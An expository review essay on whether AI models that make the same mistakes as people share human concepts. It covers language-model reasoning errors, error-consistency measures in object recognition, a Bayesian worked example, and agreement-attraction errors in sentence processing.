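# Shared mistakes as evidence that AI models have human concepts

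## The argument from shared mistakes to shared concepts

AI models often make the same mistakes as people. Some researchers take this as a sign that the models represent the world with similar concepts, and that people might therefore find it easier to teach them human values. For example, suppose soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. When asked whether the soup gets warmer or colder, people often answer "warmer", even though the soup keeps cooling because it isn't on the stove. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave everyday scenarios like this one to 142 people and 46 large language models, which are AI systems that learn by predicting text. Both groups did well when the soup was on the stove and badly when it was on the table.

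Right answers are weak evidence that a system has a particular concept, because many different systems can produce them. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) mentions an image classifier that learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. As long as the wolves stand in snow, the classifier appears to have the concept of a wolf. Its mistakes would reveal the difference, because a system that sorts by snow mislabels different photographs from one that sorts by animal.

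A question with one right answer may have dozens of wrong ones, and two systems that work in unrelated ways should scatter among them. If they keep giving the same wrong answers, a shared way of working is a better explanation than coincidence. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) illustrates this with school exams, where the wrong answers two students share may reveal a lot about how they decide. It proposes a measure of how often two systems agree beyond chance on the items both got wrong.

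Researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people want, care whether models share human concepts because of value learning, in which an AI system infers what people value from their judgments, choices or words. Value learning can work only if the system divides up situations roughly as people do. Rane and colleagues describe a young child who believes that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, stout one, and so will have trouble agreeing with an adult on a fair share.

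A concept is whatever a person or model uses to sort cases into kinds and draw conclusions about them, such as "subject of the sentence" or "harm". A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a model or brain encodes an input. In a neural network, this pattern is a long list of numbers that researchers can read directly, but they have to infer concepts. Rane and colleagues caution that even when a model's representations align with a person's, the model may not use them as a person would.

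Only characteristic errors can support the argument. These are errors that people make systematically on particular items, not random slips. The soup mistake seems to be one. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of 70 people and later repeated the questions each person had got wrong. People tended to make the same errors again (their accuracy on the first and second showing correlated at 0.60), and some defended their wrong answers. A shared error is a characteristic human error that a model also makes, on the same items or under the same conditions.

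To be evidence of shared concepts, mistakes must match more closely than many comparisons require. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay*, a blog post, argues that comparisons should consider which errors people and models make, and in what patterns, not just that everybody makes errors. *CogBattery* (2026), a set of psychological tasks with published human results, provides an example. In the n-back task, a person watches a stream of items and responds whenever the current item matches the one n places earlier. A "lure" matches an item at the wrong distance, and it draws extra false alarms from both people and models. But the models also raised false alarms at ordinary items, at a rate about 26 percentage points above the human one, so their mistakes differed from people's despite the shared effect of lures.

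### Competence and performance

Even when a model's mistakes exactly match people's, the cause may be something other than a shared concept. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when asked to show that knowledge. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) urged researchers who compare people with machines to adopt this distinction. Native English speakers sometimes say "swimmed" or lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses. They know the grammar in both cases, but their attention or working memory fails. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't know about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests they expect it to fall.

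Firestone was mostly concerned with strange machine failures, which researchers had been quick to treat as proof of deep differences. The distinction also applies to similarities, because two systems can behave alike for different reasons. Suppose people misjudge a long sentence because they have lost track of its beginning. A transformer, the network design behind current language models, can attend to the entire passage at once, so it does not have the same memory constraints, as *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) points out. If it misjudges the same sentence, it probably does so for some other reason, and the match, though real, would not be evidence of a shared concept.

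*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) compares the errors of deliberately disrupted language models with those of people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Some categories of error looked alike but arose from different internal failures. Errors in the sounds of words were common in the patients but much rarer in the models.

The soup example shows how hard it can be to tell which kind of error people are making. When people are told that the soup cooled after Ali lit the stove and are asked where it was standing, they choose "table" with high accuracy. So in some sense they know that a stove will not heat soup on a table, but they fail to use that knowledge when the question asks for the outcome. One reading is that people have the concept intact but express it faultily, in which case the mistake is weak evidence about the concept.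 Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that reading but favour another, in which people answer both questions by matching the whole scene, including its wording, to familiar patterns rather than by using an abstract model of stoves and soup. Behaviour alone is consistent with both readings, but if theirs is right, the mistake reveals a great deal about how people think about soup.

### Three rival explanations

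The shared-concept explanation is that the model makes the same kinds of mistakes as people because it represents the subject in a similar way. It has three main alternatives.

A teacher who receives two identical sets of wrong answers would first suspect copying. Similarly, a model may make the same mistakes as people because it learned from text, labels or choices that contain them. For instance, people sometimes match a verb to a nearby noun instead of its subject, and models learn from text that includes such sentences. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* acknowledges that transformers may show this effect only because the errors are in their training data, but leaves the search of that data needed to test this explanation to later work.

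A model that copies people's mistakes could learn a general habit of erring in a certain way and apply it to sentences nobody has written before. This blurs the boundary between copying and sharing concepts, because one efficient way to reproduce people's errors on new material is to represent the material as they do. The two explanations are easiest to tell apart on cases far from anything in the training data, where a shared concept should still produce human mistakes, but a copied habit should stop working or produce errors people don't make.

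According to the common-difficulty explanation, models share mistakes because some questions are hard for almost any system of a given ability, and some wrong answers tempt nearly everyone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on a large set of four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more, even after allowing for a common developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because one wrong option was attractive.

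These comparisons are between models, which learn from much the same text, so the figures reflect both tempting options and shared training. Difficulty doesn't explain everything either. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested people and models on seven kinds of sentence that people find hard. The gap between human and model performance averaged 0.17 on garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong first interpretation, and 0.35 on the other kinds. If the difficulty came only from the sentences, we would expect models to track people about equally well on all of them.

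The third rival explanation is a training artefact, an error that looks human but comes from a step in the model's training that has no human counterpart. Developers build a modern assistant in two stages. They first train a base model, which only learns to predict text. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant, typically with example conversations and rewards for preferred answers. Suppose the rewards favour cautious answers. On any question where people also lean towards caution, the model will seem to have a human bias, even though it acquired that bias in a way that people don't.

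The natural check is to compare the assistant with its base model, since post-training cannot have caused an error the base model already makes. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) does a more thorough version of this for 32 cognitive biases. The study first trained the same base models on the same instructions with different random seeds, to measure how much of each bias was due to chance. It then separated the effect of the instruction data from that of pretraining, and found that the biases originate mainly in pretraining, though finetuning can shift them. A model could still have copied those biases from its pretraining text, so this check can rule out post-training as the source of an error but not the other explanations.

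### What five matches are worth

A small calculation shows what repeated matches can and cannot establish. Suppose a person and a model both answer some four-option questions incorrectly, so each picks one of three wrong options. If they have the same concepts, assume they pick the same wrong option with probability 0.8. Assume the probability is also 0.8 under copying. If they process the question in unrelated ways and the three wrong options are equally tempting, the probability is 1/3. Before seeing any answers, an observer assigns a probability of 0.3 to shared concepts, 0.3 to copying and 0.4 to unrelated processing. The person and the model then match on five questions in a row.

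Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, then rescales the results to add up to one. Five independent matches have probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.328, under either of the first two explanations, and (1/3)⁵, or about 0.004, under the third. The products are 0.098, 0.098 and 0.0016.

| Explanation | Before | Probability of one match | After five matches |
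|---|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.496 |
| Copying | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.496 |
| Unrelated processing | 0.4 | 1/3 | 0.008 |

The matching mistakes almost rule out unrelated processing, but they don't favour shared concepts over copying or the reverse, because each match is equally probable under both. Five hundred more matches wouldn't change that. To separate the two explanations, an observer needs evidence that one predicts and the other does not.

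The numbers are invented, and the conclusion about unrelated processing depends on them. The most doubtful is the 1/3 chance that unrelated systems choose the same wrong option. If some wrong options are so tempting that even unrelated systems agree 60% of the time, the rate Kim and colleagues found between models, the same five matches give probabilities of 0.43 for shared concepts, 0.43 for copying and 0.14 for unrelated processing. That last probability is small, but not small enough to rule the explanation out. The calculation also assumes that the matches are independent, and five questions that involve the same misconception are closer to one observation than to five.

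Real matches are also less consistent than those in the example. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) used records of how students answered 3,202 four-option questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. They gave the questions to ten models of various sizes and looked at the ones each model got wrong. When the models saw all the options and chose a letter, their wrong answer was the students' most popular wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time. These rates are only roughly comparable to the example, which compares a model with one student rather than with the students' most popular mistake. The best rate is about three matches in five. With three matches and two mismatches, the original calculation gives 0.33, 0.33 and 0.35, hardly different from the starting point, because each mismatch counts against the first two explanations. Over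 hundreds of questions, a rate of 59% is clearly above chance but also clearly below 0.8, so the sensible conclusion would be that neither chance nor 0.8 describes these models.

Liu and colleagues also had the same models score the text of each answer to the same questions separately, without seeing the alternatives side by side. The rate fell to between 39% and 44%. The models' concepts of physics or biology, whatever they are, presumably did not change between the two formats, so a good part of the resemblance to students came from how the models had to respond, which is a matter of performance.

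### The 2023 forum exchange

Much of this argument had already taken place on a smaller scale in 2023, under the post *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* on the forum LessWrong. The post argued that a system can predict a process well without working like that process. For example, a person can work out in their head what a Python program will print without translating it into machine code and running the instructions one by one, as the computer does. The post also asked whether a language model that aliens built from their own internet would think like the aliens or like the language models we have. Good predictions of alien text would not settle the question. On this view, human-looking errors are "not much evidence" of human-like cognition.

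The author gave two explanations for such errors. The first, the common-difficulty explanation, was that at certain tasks a model happens to be about as good as a person who is not concentrating. The second was that some prediction tasks have no clear right answer, so it is unclear what would count as a mistake. The examples came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model long out of use, which had to continue transcripts of Python sessions. One of the transcripts could not have come from a working interpreter, so a reader can only guess what the next line ought to be. A current model with access to an interpreter can simply run the code. But the argument does not depend on these examples, and it applies equally to the mistakes of newer models.

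One commenter thought the evidence supported the opposite conclusion and posted a list of more than a dozen studies that compare language models with human brains. The commenter considered no single study decisive and relied on their combined weight. Another reader had looked at one or two papers of this kind and found them very weak. The post's author skimmed the list and conceded that language models resemble the parts of the brain that process language, but denied that they resemble human cognition as a whole.

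Linguists were still having much the same dispute in 2026. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies to critics who doubt that language models can teach us much about human language. One of them, Resnik, also uses an example about aliens, and asks why anyone would expect the aliens' boxes to work like human cognition. The paper accepts this as a good picture of the current situation, but answers that researchers keep finding parallels between the representations that linguists have proposed and those that emerge in neural models. This empirical answer seems the right kind, since it is about what is inside the boxes. It is also, in effect, a concession that similar behaviour would not have been enough.

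In the 2023 thread, the commenter whose earlier remarks had inspired the Python examples suggested that models might make the same mistakes as inattentive people because a model and a person making a snap judgment are doing the same sort of thing, rather than because models learned from what people wrote. The commenter admitted that this could easily be wrong and proposed a test. A complex but partly predictable sequence would be played to a person as sound and fed to an untrained transformer as tokens, the units of data it reads. The test would then check whether the two make the same types of errors on a part of the sequence that is new to both.

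This test is useful because there are no human mistakes about the sequence for the model to copy. In the worked example, the probability of a match under copying would drop from 0.8 to 1/3, and five matches would then raise the probability of shared concepts to 0.97. Tempting wrong answers would still weaken the evidence. If both rival explanations produce matches 60% of the time, the same five matches leave the probability of shared concepts at 0.64. A success would also suggest only that people and transformers learn sequences in a similar way, which would not show that they have the same concept of harm. The post's author thought the experiment could be informative, but doubted that any comparison of errors would be convincing without examining the mechanisms behind them.

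Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) have since done something close to it in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*. Over seven days, 102 adults learned Brocanto2, a miniature artificial language with its own grammar, by judging sentences and being told whether their judgments were right. Small transformers learned the same language from scratch, one by predicting the next word and another by judging grammaticality with corrections. People reached 79% accuracy at best, and the model that learned from corrections reached 100%. The internal representations of the word-predicting model resembled the pattern of people's judgments more closely early in training, but those of the correction-trained model did by the end.

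The two models had the same architecture, yet the representations in their corresponding layers correlated at only about 0.08. How closely a model resembled people evidently depended on what it was learning to do and how far its training had progressed. But Yang and colleagues compared representations with judgments, rather than comparing mistakes with mistakes as the commenter had wanted.

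## Object recognition: do models misclassify the same images as people?

In object recognition, researchers can compare people's mistakes directly with a model's. They show both the same distorted pictures, have each pick a label such as "dog" or "chair" from the same short list, and check whether they get the same pictures wrong. Copying is also less likely to explain shared mistakes here than in text. Image models do learn from labels and captions that people wrote, but those people were usually looking at clear photographs. Hardly anyone publishes the wrong guesses of a person who saw a blurred bear for a fifth of a second, so a model has few such mistakes to copy.

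### Measuring the overlap

The usual measure is error consistency, or κ (kappa), which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted from a statistic for comparing human raters. Two observers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. Then

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the agreement that two observers with those accuracies would reach if their errors were independent. A κ of 0 means the errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means both observers misclassify exactly the same images.

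Suppose a person labels 80 of 100 images correctly and a model labels 90 correctly. By chance, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so expected agreement is 0.74. If observed agreement is 0.80, κ is 0.06/0.26, or about 0.23. Five of the model's ten errors are then on images the person also got wrong, compared with two expected by chance.

This pair could never reach a κ of 1. Even if the person shares all ten of the model's errors, the two still disagree about the ten other images that the person missed. Observed agreement can be at most 0.90 (one minus the difference between the accuracies), which limits κ to 0.16/0.26, or about 0.62. The ceiling depends heavily on how accurate the model is:

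| Model's accuracy (person: 80%) | Expected agreement | Highest possible agreement | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 95% | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 99% | 0.794 | 0.81 | 0.08 |

So a very accurate or very inaccurate model gets a low κ whatever its concepts are. A very accurate model might have exactly the person's concepts and differ only in perceiving the images better. Geirhos and colleagues derived these limits, and noted that κ corrects for accuracy but still depends on it.

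κ also doesn't depend on which wrong label each observer chose. Suppose a person and a model both fail to recognise the silhouette of a bear. It counts as agreement if both call it a dog, and equally if one says "dog" and the other "truck", although only a shared label suggests that they saw the same thing in it. Misclassification agreement, the measure that *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* proposed, compares the labels on the images that both got wrong, and has the same form as κ. If the labels match on 40% of those images, and the two observers' habits of using each label predict 10%, the score is (0.40 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 0.33. A gap in accuracy doesn't limit this score in the way it limits κ, but an accurate model leaves few shared errors to count.

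### Early results with distorted images

In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with sixteen convolutional networks, which analyse an image by combining small local patches. All sixteen had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. In the largest experiment, 1,280 images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and the shape counted as the right answer. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.331. The κ with people was 0.068 for ResNet-50, a standard network, and 0.066 for CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the visual cortex. The two networks had a κ of 0.711 with each other. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies.

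That conclusion is probably right, but 0.068 is weaker evidence for it than it looks. ResNet-50 named the shape on 18% of the images, and people named it on about 78%. With accuracies that far apart, κ can't exceed about 0.12. The reported figures imply that a person was also right on about 90% of the images ResNet-50 got right, more than the 78% expected by chance. ResNet-50's 18% accuracy is better evidence of a difference. The network mostly relied on texture and people relied on shape, much as the classifier in the earlier example relied on snow instead of wolves.

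Versions of the network trained on restyled pictures relied more on shape. As the share of shape-based decisions rose from 21% to 81%, κ with people rose from about 0.07 to 0.195. The network's errors may have become more human as it attended more to what people attend to. But because shape was the right answer, relying on it also made the network more accurate and raised the maximum possible κ.

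Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, repeated the comparison with 52 models, 90 people and 17 kinds of altered image, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise. Models trained on much more data tended to make more human-like errors, but only on some kinds of image. On five kinds, where people were generally more accurate than models, a model's accuracy predicted its κ with people almost perfectly. On the other twelve, where models were more accurate than people, κ did not rise with model accuracy.

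The ceiling on κ would push the results in the same direction. Where people are more accurate than the model, improving the model narrows the gap and raises the ceiling, but where the model is already more accurate, improving it widens the gap and lowers the ceiling. Part of the gain on the five kinds may therefore come from how κ is calculated, though this doesn't show that the gain was an illusion.

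CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from 400 million images with accompanying text, was among the models closest to people in the 2021 study. To test whether better labels explained this, Geirhos and colleagues had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet training photographs and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. The resulting model was hardly more human-like than an ordinary ResNet-50, so imitating CLIP's answers on clear photographs was evidently not enough to acquire its errors on distorted ones. Training on more images wasn't enough to produce human-like errors either, because Noisy Student learned from 300 million images and was very accurate but had a low κ with people.

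### New distortions and the problem of difficulty

By 2025, blur and noise were no longer much of a test for models trained on web images, which contain plenty of both. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions that hardly ever occur online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with small stickers cut from unrelated photographs. They tested 58 models and collected 11,400 answers from 19 people in a laboratory. The best model averaged 67.5% correct, compared with 47.0% for the average person and 55.2% for the best person.

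In a plot of the results, κ between models and people ranges from 0.15 to 0.45, though the main text gives a range of 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues concluded that models had become more accurate without becoming more human-like. The ceiling on κ explains only part of the low agreement, since κ could have reached about 0.6 for the best model and an average person. The distortions are a separate reason to suspect that models and people use different strategies. At the highest setting, stickers covered about 92% of the object, yet some models still found the right label, apparently from what remained of the background. However, each image had only one human response, so it is unknown how closely two people would have agreed.

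Even the positive values of κ are hard to interpret, because the images ranged from easy to nearly impossible. Suppose a person and a model each get 90% of the mildly distorted images right and 20% of the severely distorted ones, and their errors are independent within each group, so κ is 0 in both. If a researcher pools equal numbers of the two, κ rises to about 0.49, because both observers fail mostly on the severe images. The common-difficulty explanation can therefore account for a κ well above 0 without any shared concept. Li and colleagues appear to have compared each model with a single list of human answers across all levels of distortion, in which case some of their κ comes from this pooling. The 2021 study avoided the problem by calculating κ separately at each level and averaging the results.

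Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted the distortions by how hard people found them. They reused 14 of the 17 image sets from 2021. For each distortion at each strength, they measured how far human accuracy fell below its level on undistorted images, in units of the normal spread between people. They then used a statistical model to sort these conditions into four groups: barely distorted, moderately hard, very hard, and so hard that people were guessing. They left the last group out of the comparison with models because even people's errors showed little pattern there, so the comparison would have been meaningless.

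The 31 models tested were of three types: convolutional networks; vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other; and vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from images paired with text. Each model's score was the average of its κ and its misclassification agreement with people, divided by the same average for pairs of people.

| Type of model | Moderately hard images | Very hard images |
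|---|---|---|
| Vision-language models | Among the most human-like | Among the most human-like |
| Convolutional networks | Among the most human-like | Least human-like |
| Vision transformers | Least human-like | About level with vision-language models |

Convolutional networks thus made errors similar to people's on moderately hard images but not on harder ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that texture and shape usually go together in a lightly distorted picture, so a system that relies on texture can fail on the same images as one that relies on shape. If so, the networks and people shared errors despite recognizing objects differently, and only harder images exposed the difference.

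The ceiling on κ still complicates these results, because images that are equally hard for people are not equally hard for every model. Convolutional networks did badly on heavily blurred images, which alone would pull their κ towards zero. But they also rarely chose the same wrong labels as people on very hard images, and misclassification agreement doesn't have that ceiling. Together, the two measures are much better evidence than κ alone that these networks' mistakes differ from people's. The low rank of vision transformers on moderately hard images is less certain, because they were often more accurate than the other types, which may have lowered their κ.

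The wrong labels also provided information that κ does not capture. With low-contrast images, people agreed closely about which ones were too hard, but their wrong answers rarely matched. With one kind of local scrambling, κ was fairly low, but the wrong labels matched unusually often, both between people and between people and models. When an image merely hides its subject, people have to guess, but an image that suggests something else misleads everyone in the same way. A shared error reveals much about what the observer saw only in the second case, and even then the misleading cue may be so strong that almost any system would follow it.

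No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with one another. On some moderately hard images, several models came close to people in their choice of wrong labels, but not in the overall score. Xu and colleagues conclude that people share more visual features with each other than with any of the models.

### Four models that reach the human level

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, found some exceptions. They tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes from the 2020 study and reused the answers from its ten human observers. The models ranged from small image classifiers to commercial systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which none of the earlier κ comparisons had included. People were right 71.9% of the time, and pairs of people had an average κ of 0.489.

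Thirty-four models were more accurate than people, and four of these also matched or exceeded the human κ:

| Model | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |

The other 30 models had a median κ of 78% of the human level. Accuracy was a poor predictor of κ, with a rank correlation of only 0.38. A difference in accuracy between a person and a model limits how high κ can be, but this limit doesn't explain the shortfall. A person who is right 72% of the time and a model that is right 85% of the time could reach a κ of about 0.62, so all 30 models could have scored higher.

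These results show that a model can become more accurate than people without its errors becoming less human, but they are fragile. Claude Opus 4.6 got only 18 silhouettes wrong, so its κ depends on which 18 they were, and its margin of error includes the human level. With 45 models tested on 80 images, a few will score high partly by luck. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had a much lower κ than 4.6 at similar accuracy, which suggests that either chance or some detail of training matters a great deal. Athreya and Malladi favour training as the explanation, but the companies don't disclose enough about it for anyone to check.

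In a task closer to concepts, the same study by Athreya and Malladi showed each model three objects and asked which was the odd one out. Claude Opus 4.6, the most human-like model on silhouettes, made the usual human choice on 40% of 500 trials. A model that always picked the same position would have scored 39%. GPT-5.5 scored 56%, still far below the 86% rate at which people's usual choice repeats when researchers ask again. Perhaps Claude Opus 4.6 had trouble with the numbered layout of the pictures. But if the result is right, a model can make mistakes on the same silhouettes as people without grouping objects as people do, so the silhouettes alone are not enough to infer shared concepts.

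### Errors that models share with each other

Models often share more errors with each other than with people. In the 2020 study, the pair with the highest κ (0.793) was two convolutional networks with quite different designs, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. The 2021 study found that on sketches most models formed one large cluster, whatever their design or training method, and people formed another. A few models with very large training sets, including CLIP, fell between the two.

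Geirhos and colleagues thought the training data might be responsible. Any sufficiently flexible model that learns from the same photographs may discover the same shortcuts, such as going by texture. They checked this by comparing ResNet-50 with a different network trained on the same photographs, and then with another ResNet-50 trained on restyled ones. On images reduced to their edges, κ was 0.68 for the different network and only 0.10 for the identical network with different training. On silhouettes the figures were 0.71 and 0.67, so the data don't explain everything. (Different training also changes accuracy, which probably exaggerates some of these contrasts.)

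Language models also share many of their mistakes with each other. Besides their 71 models, Kim and colleagues examined 349 from a public leaderboard. Every pair gave the same wrong answer more often than the 12.7% expected from random choice. Models agreed more if they had the same developer, the same underlying design or a similar size. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. The share of models choosing the most popular wrong option on each of these questions varied fairly evenly from 23% to 100%, whereas random choice among the nine wrong options would have produced a share of about 23%. Where all 37 models chose the same option, they could sometimes have been right and the answer key wrong.

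Tempting wrong options inflate such raw rates. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this. It takes the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and measures how often both give the same wrong answer. It then subtracts the rate expected by chance and rescales the difference, as κ does. Suppose at least one model is wrong on 40 questions, both are wrong on 20, and they give the same wrong answer on 12. The raw rate is 12/40, or 0.30. It is the product of how often the models fail together (20/40) and how often they then agree (12/20), so it combines what κ measures with what misclassification agreement measures. If the rate expected by chance is 0.10, the corrected score is (0.30 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or about 0.22.

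None of these language-model studies tested people on the same questions, so they can't show whether the models' mistakes are more like each other's than like people's. The image studies did test people, and they mostly found that the models' mistakes are more like each other's.

This weakens the argument from shared mistakes in two ways. First, models whose errors correlate provide less evidence than the same number of independent models. If the errors of n models correlate at r, the models carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Thirty models with a correlation of 0.7 are then equivalent to about 1.4 independent models. So when a study reports that dozens of models fall for the same illusion as people, the result is closer to one coincidence than to dozens.

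The overlap also suggests where the errors come from. In most of the image experiments, people fall outside the models' cluster. They would fall inside it if models agreed simply because all good systems arrive at the same concepts as people. Something that the models share and people lack must therefore explain much of the models' agreement, and training data is the obvious candidate. This makes a match with people more informative when it involves errors that other models don't make. On sketches, the 2021 study found the first models with a higher κ with people than with standard models. That is the right kind of evidence, although κ favours pairs with similar accuracy and these models were also among the more accurate.

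### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Researchers often rank models by how well they predict human behaviour and assume that the top model represents the world most like people do. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) tested whether such a ranking can identify the correct model when the correct model is already known.

Avitan and Golan used the same kind of odd-one-out task, with 4.5 million human choices about photographs of 1,854 objects. A researcher can calculate which two of three objects are most similar in a model's representations, and the remaining object is the model's choice. Models predict people's choices better if the researcher first adjusts the representations to fit a large sample of human choices, by stretching some dimensions and mixing others. With this adjustment, several of the 20 models in the study predicted people's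 choices almost as well as is possible given how inconsistent people's answers are, and no single model was clearly the best.

They then replaced the people with a model. One of the 20, already adjusted to human choices, generated artificial answers with as much random variation as people show. All 20 models, including the one that had produced the answers, started afresh and tried to fit them. If the method works, the source should predict new answers best. With 100,000 trials, which would be a large experiment by ordinary standards, it did so less than half the time. With 4.2 million it still won less than 80% of the time. (Picking a model at random would succeed 5% of the time.)

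One version of CLIP was repeatedly misidentified as the source of data that another model had generated. Models whose representations had needed the most adjustment to match people were especially hard to identify, because the adjustment had removed much of what made them distinctive. Giving every model the same number of adjustable values didn't help. Without any adjustment, the source was easier to identify, but all the models were considerably worse at predicting people.

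The result doesn't apply directly to κ, which involves no fitting. It is still a serious warning for the shared-concept explanation, because similarity judgments test concepts more directly than misread silhouettes do, and in this simulation millions of them could not reliably distinguish one model's representation from another's. Comparing models with people is harder still, because the simulation always included the true source among the candidates, and no candidate is a human mind. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing images on which the models make different predictions, since more data of the same kind stops helping.

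## Subject-verb agreement: mistakes caused by a nearby noun

Researchers can design sentences more precisely than photographs, because they can change a single letter and nothing else. That makes it easier to find cases where rival explanations predict different mistakes. One well-studied mistake is "the key to the cabinets were rusty". The subject is "key", so the verb should be "was", but people sometimes say "were", and readers tend to overlook the error. This is agreement attraction, the tendency to match a verb to a nearby noun instead of its subject. Linguists call the nearby noun, here "cabinets", the attractor.

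### Where people make the mistake

Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, credit Bock and Miller (1991) with the first systematic study of these errors. Bock and Miller played people sentence openings such as "the key to the cabinets" and asked them to repeat each opening and finish the sentence. People chose the wrong verb form much more often when the nearby noun differed in number from the subject.

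Attraction also affects reading. *Agreement attraction in comprehension* (Wagers, Lau and Phillips, 2009) measured it with self-paced reading, in which people press a button to reveal each word and take longer on words that cause trouble. Readers slowed down at the wrong verb in sentences like "the key to the cabinet were rusty", but less so when the nearby noun was plural ("cabinets").

The experiments independently varied whether the subject was singular or plural, whether the attractor was singular or plural, and whether the verb was correct. The attractor reliably mattered only when a singular subject had an incorrect plural verb. A plural attractor didn't slow people down when the verb was correct, as in "the slogan on the posters was". When the subject was plural, the attractor had no reliable effect, whether the verb was correct or not.

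The lack of an effect with plural subjects is the less certain of these results. Linzen and Leonard showed 384 people the beginnings of sentences and had them choose between "is" and "are". Attraction was stronger with singular subjects, but it also occurred with plural ones. Perhaps plural subjects also produce the effect in reading, but it is too small to detect in noisy reading times.

### Two accounts of the human mistake

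The leading account of these mistakes is cue-based retrieval. People can keep only a few things in the focus of attention, so when they reach a verb, they have to use cues from it to retrieve its subject from memory. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference in Human Sentence Processing* (Timkey and Linzen, 2023) explains that "were" prompts a search for something that is a subject and is plural. In "the key to the cabinet were", "key" matches the subject cue and "cabinet" matches neither cue. In "the key to the cabinets were", "key" still matches the subject cue, but "cabinets" matches the plural cue. The reader sometimes retrieves "cabinets" by mistake and, because it agrees with the verb, doesn't notice the error.

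This explains why correct sentences cause no trouble. In "the key to the cabinets was", "key" matches all of the verb's cues and "cabinets" matches none. Alternatively, as Wagers and colleagues suggest, readers may search their memory only when the verb doesn't have the number they expected. Explaining why plural subjects show no effect requires a further assumption, for instance that singular is the default and "was" therefore supplies no number cue for a singular attractor to match.

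The search can also pick the wrong noun because its meaning fits the verb. A drawer can't cut bread, but people find "the drawer with the knife cut the bread" more plausible than "the drawer with the handle cut the bread", because a knife can cut.

A rival account, feature percolation, treats a sentence as a tree of phrases within phrases. The plural marking on "cabinets" sometimes moves up the tree to the larger phrase "the key to the cabinets", so the whole subject counts as plural. Singular nouns have no such marking, which explains why they are weaker attractors. An attractor deeper in the tree should also cause fewer errors, because its marking has further to travel. Consistent with this, Bock and Cutting found in 1992 that people made somewhat fewer errors after "the demo tape that promoted the rock singers", where the attractor is inside a relative clause, than after "the demo tape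 from the popular rock singers", where it is in a prepositional phrase.

Two of the reading results are hard to reconcile with percolation. If readers sometimes took "the slogan on the posters" to be plural, the correct verb "was" should sometimes slow them down, but it didn't. Wagers and colleagues also found attraction in sentences such as "the marines who the officer want to promote". The attractor, "marines", is higher in the tree than "officer", the subject of "want", so its plural marking would have to travel down. Retrieval allows for this because a search of memory can pick up a noun from anywhere in the sentence.

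Retrieval therefore explains more of the evidence, although it may also be incomplete. On both accounts, people who make the mistake usually know what a subject is. In the terms Firestone borrowed from cognitive science, the mistake is a failure of performance.

### Recurrent networks

The first neural networks tested for attraction were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. In 2016 Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg trained such networks on Wikipedia sentences to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. The networks were wrong on less than 1% of new sentences, but more often when there was an attractor. This raised the possibility that they represented sentences as people do.

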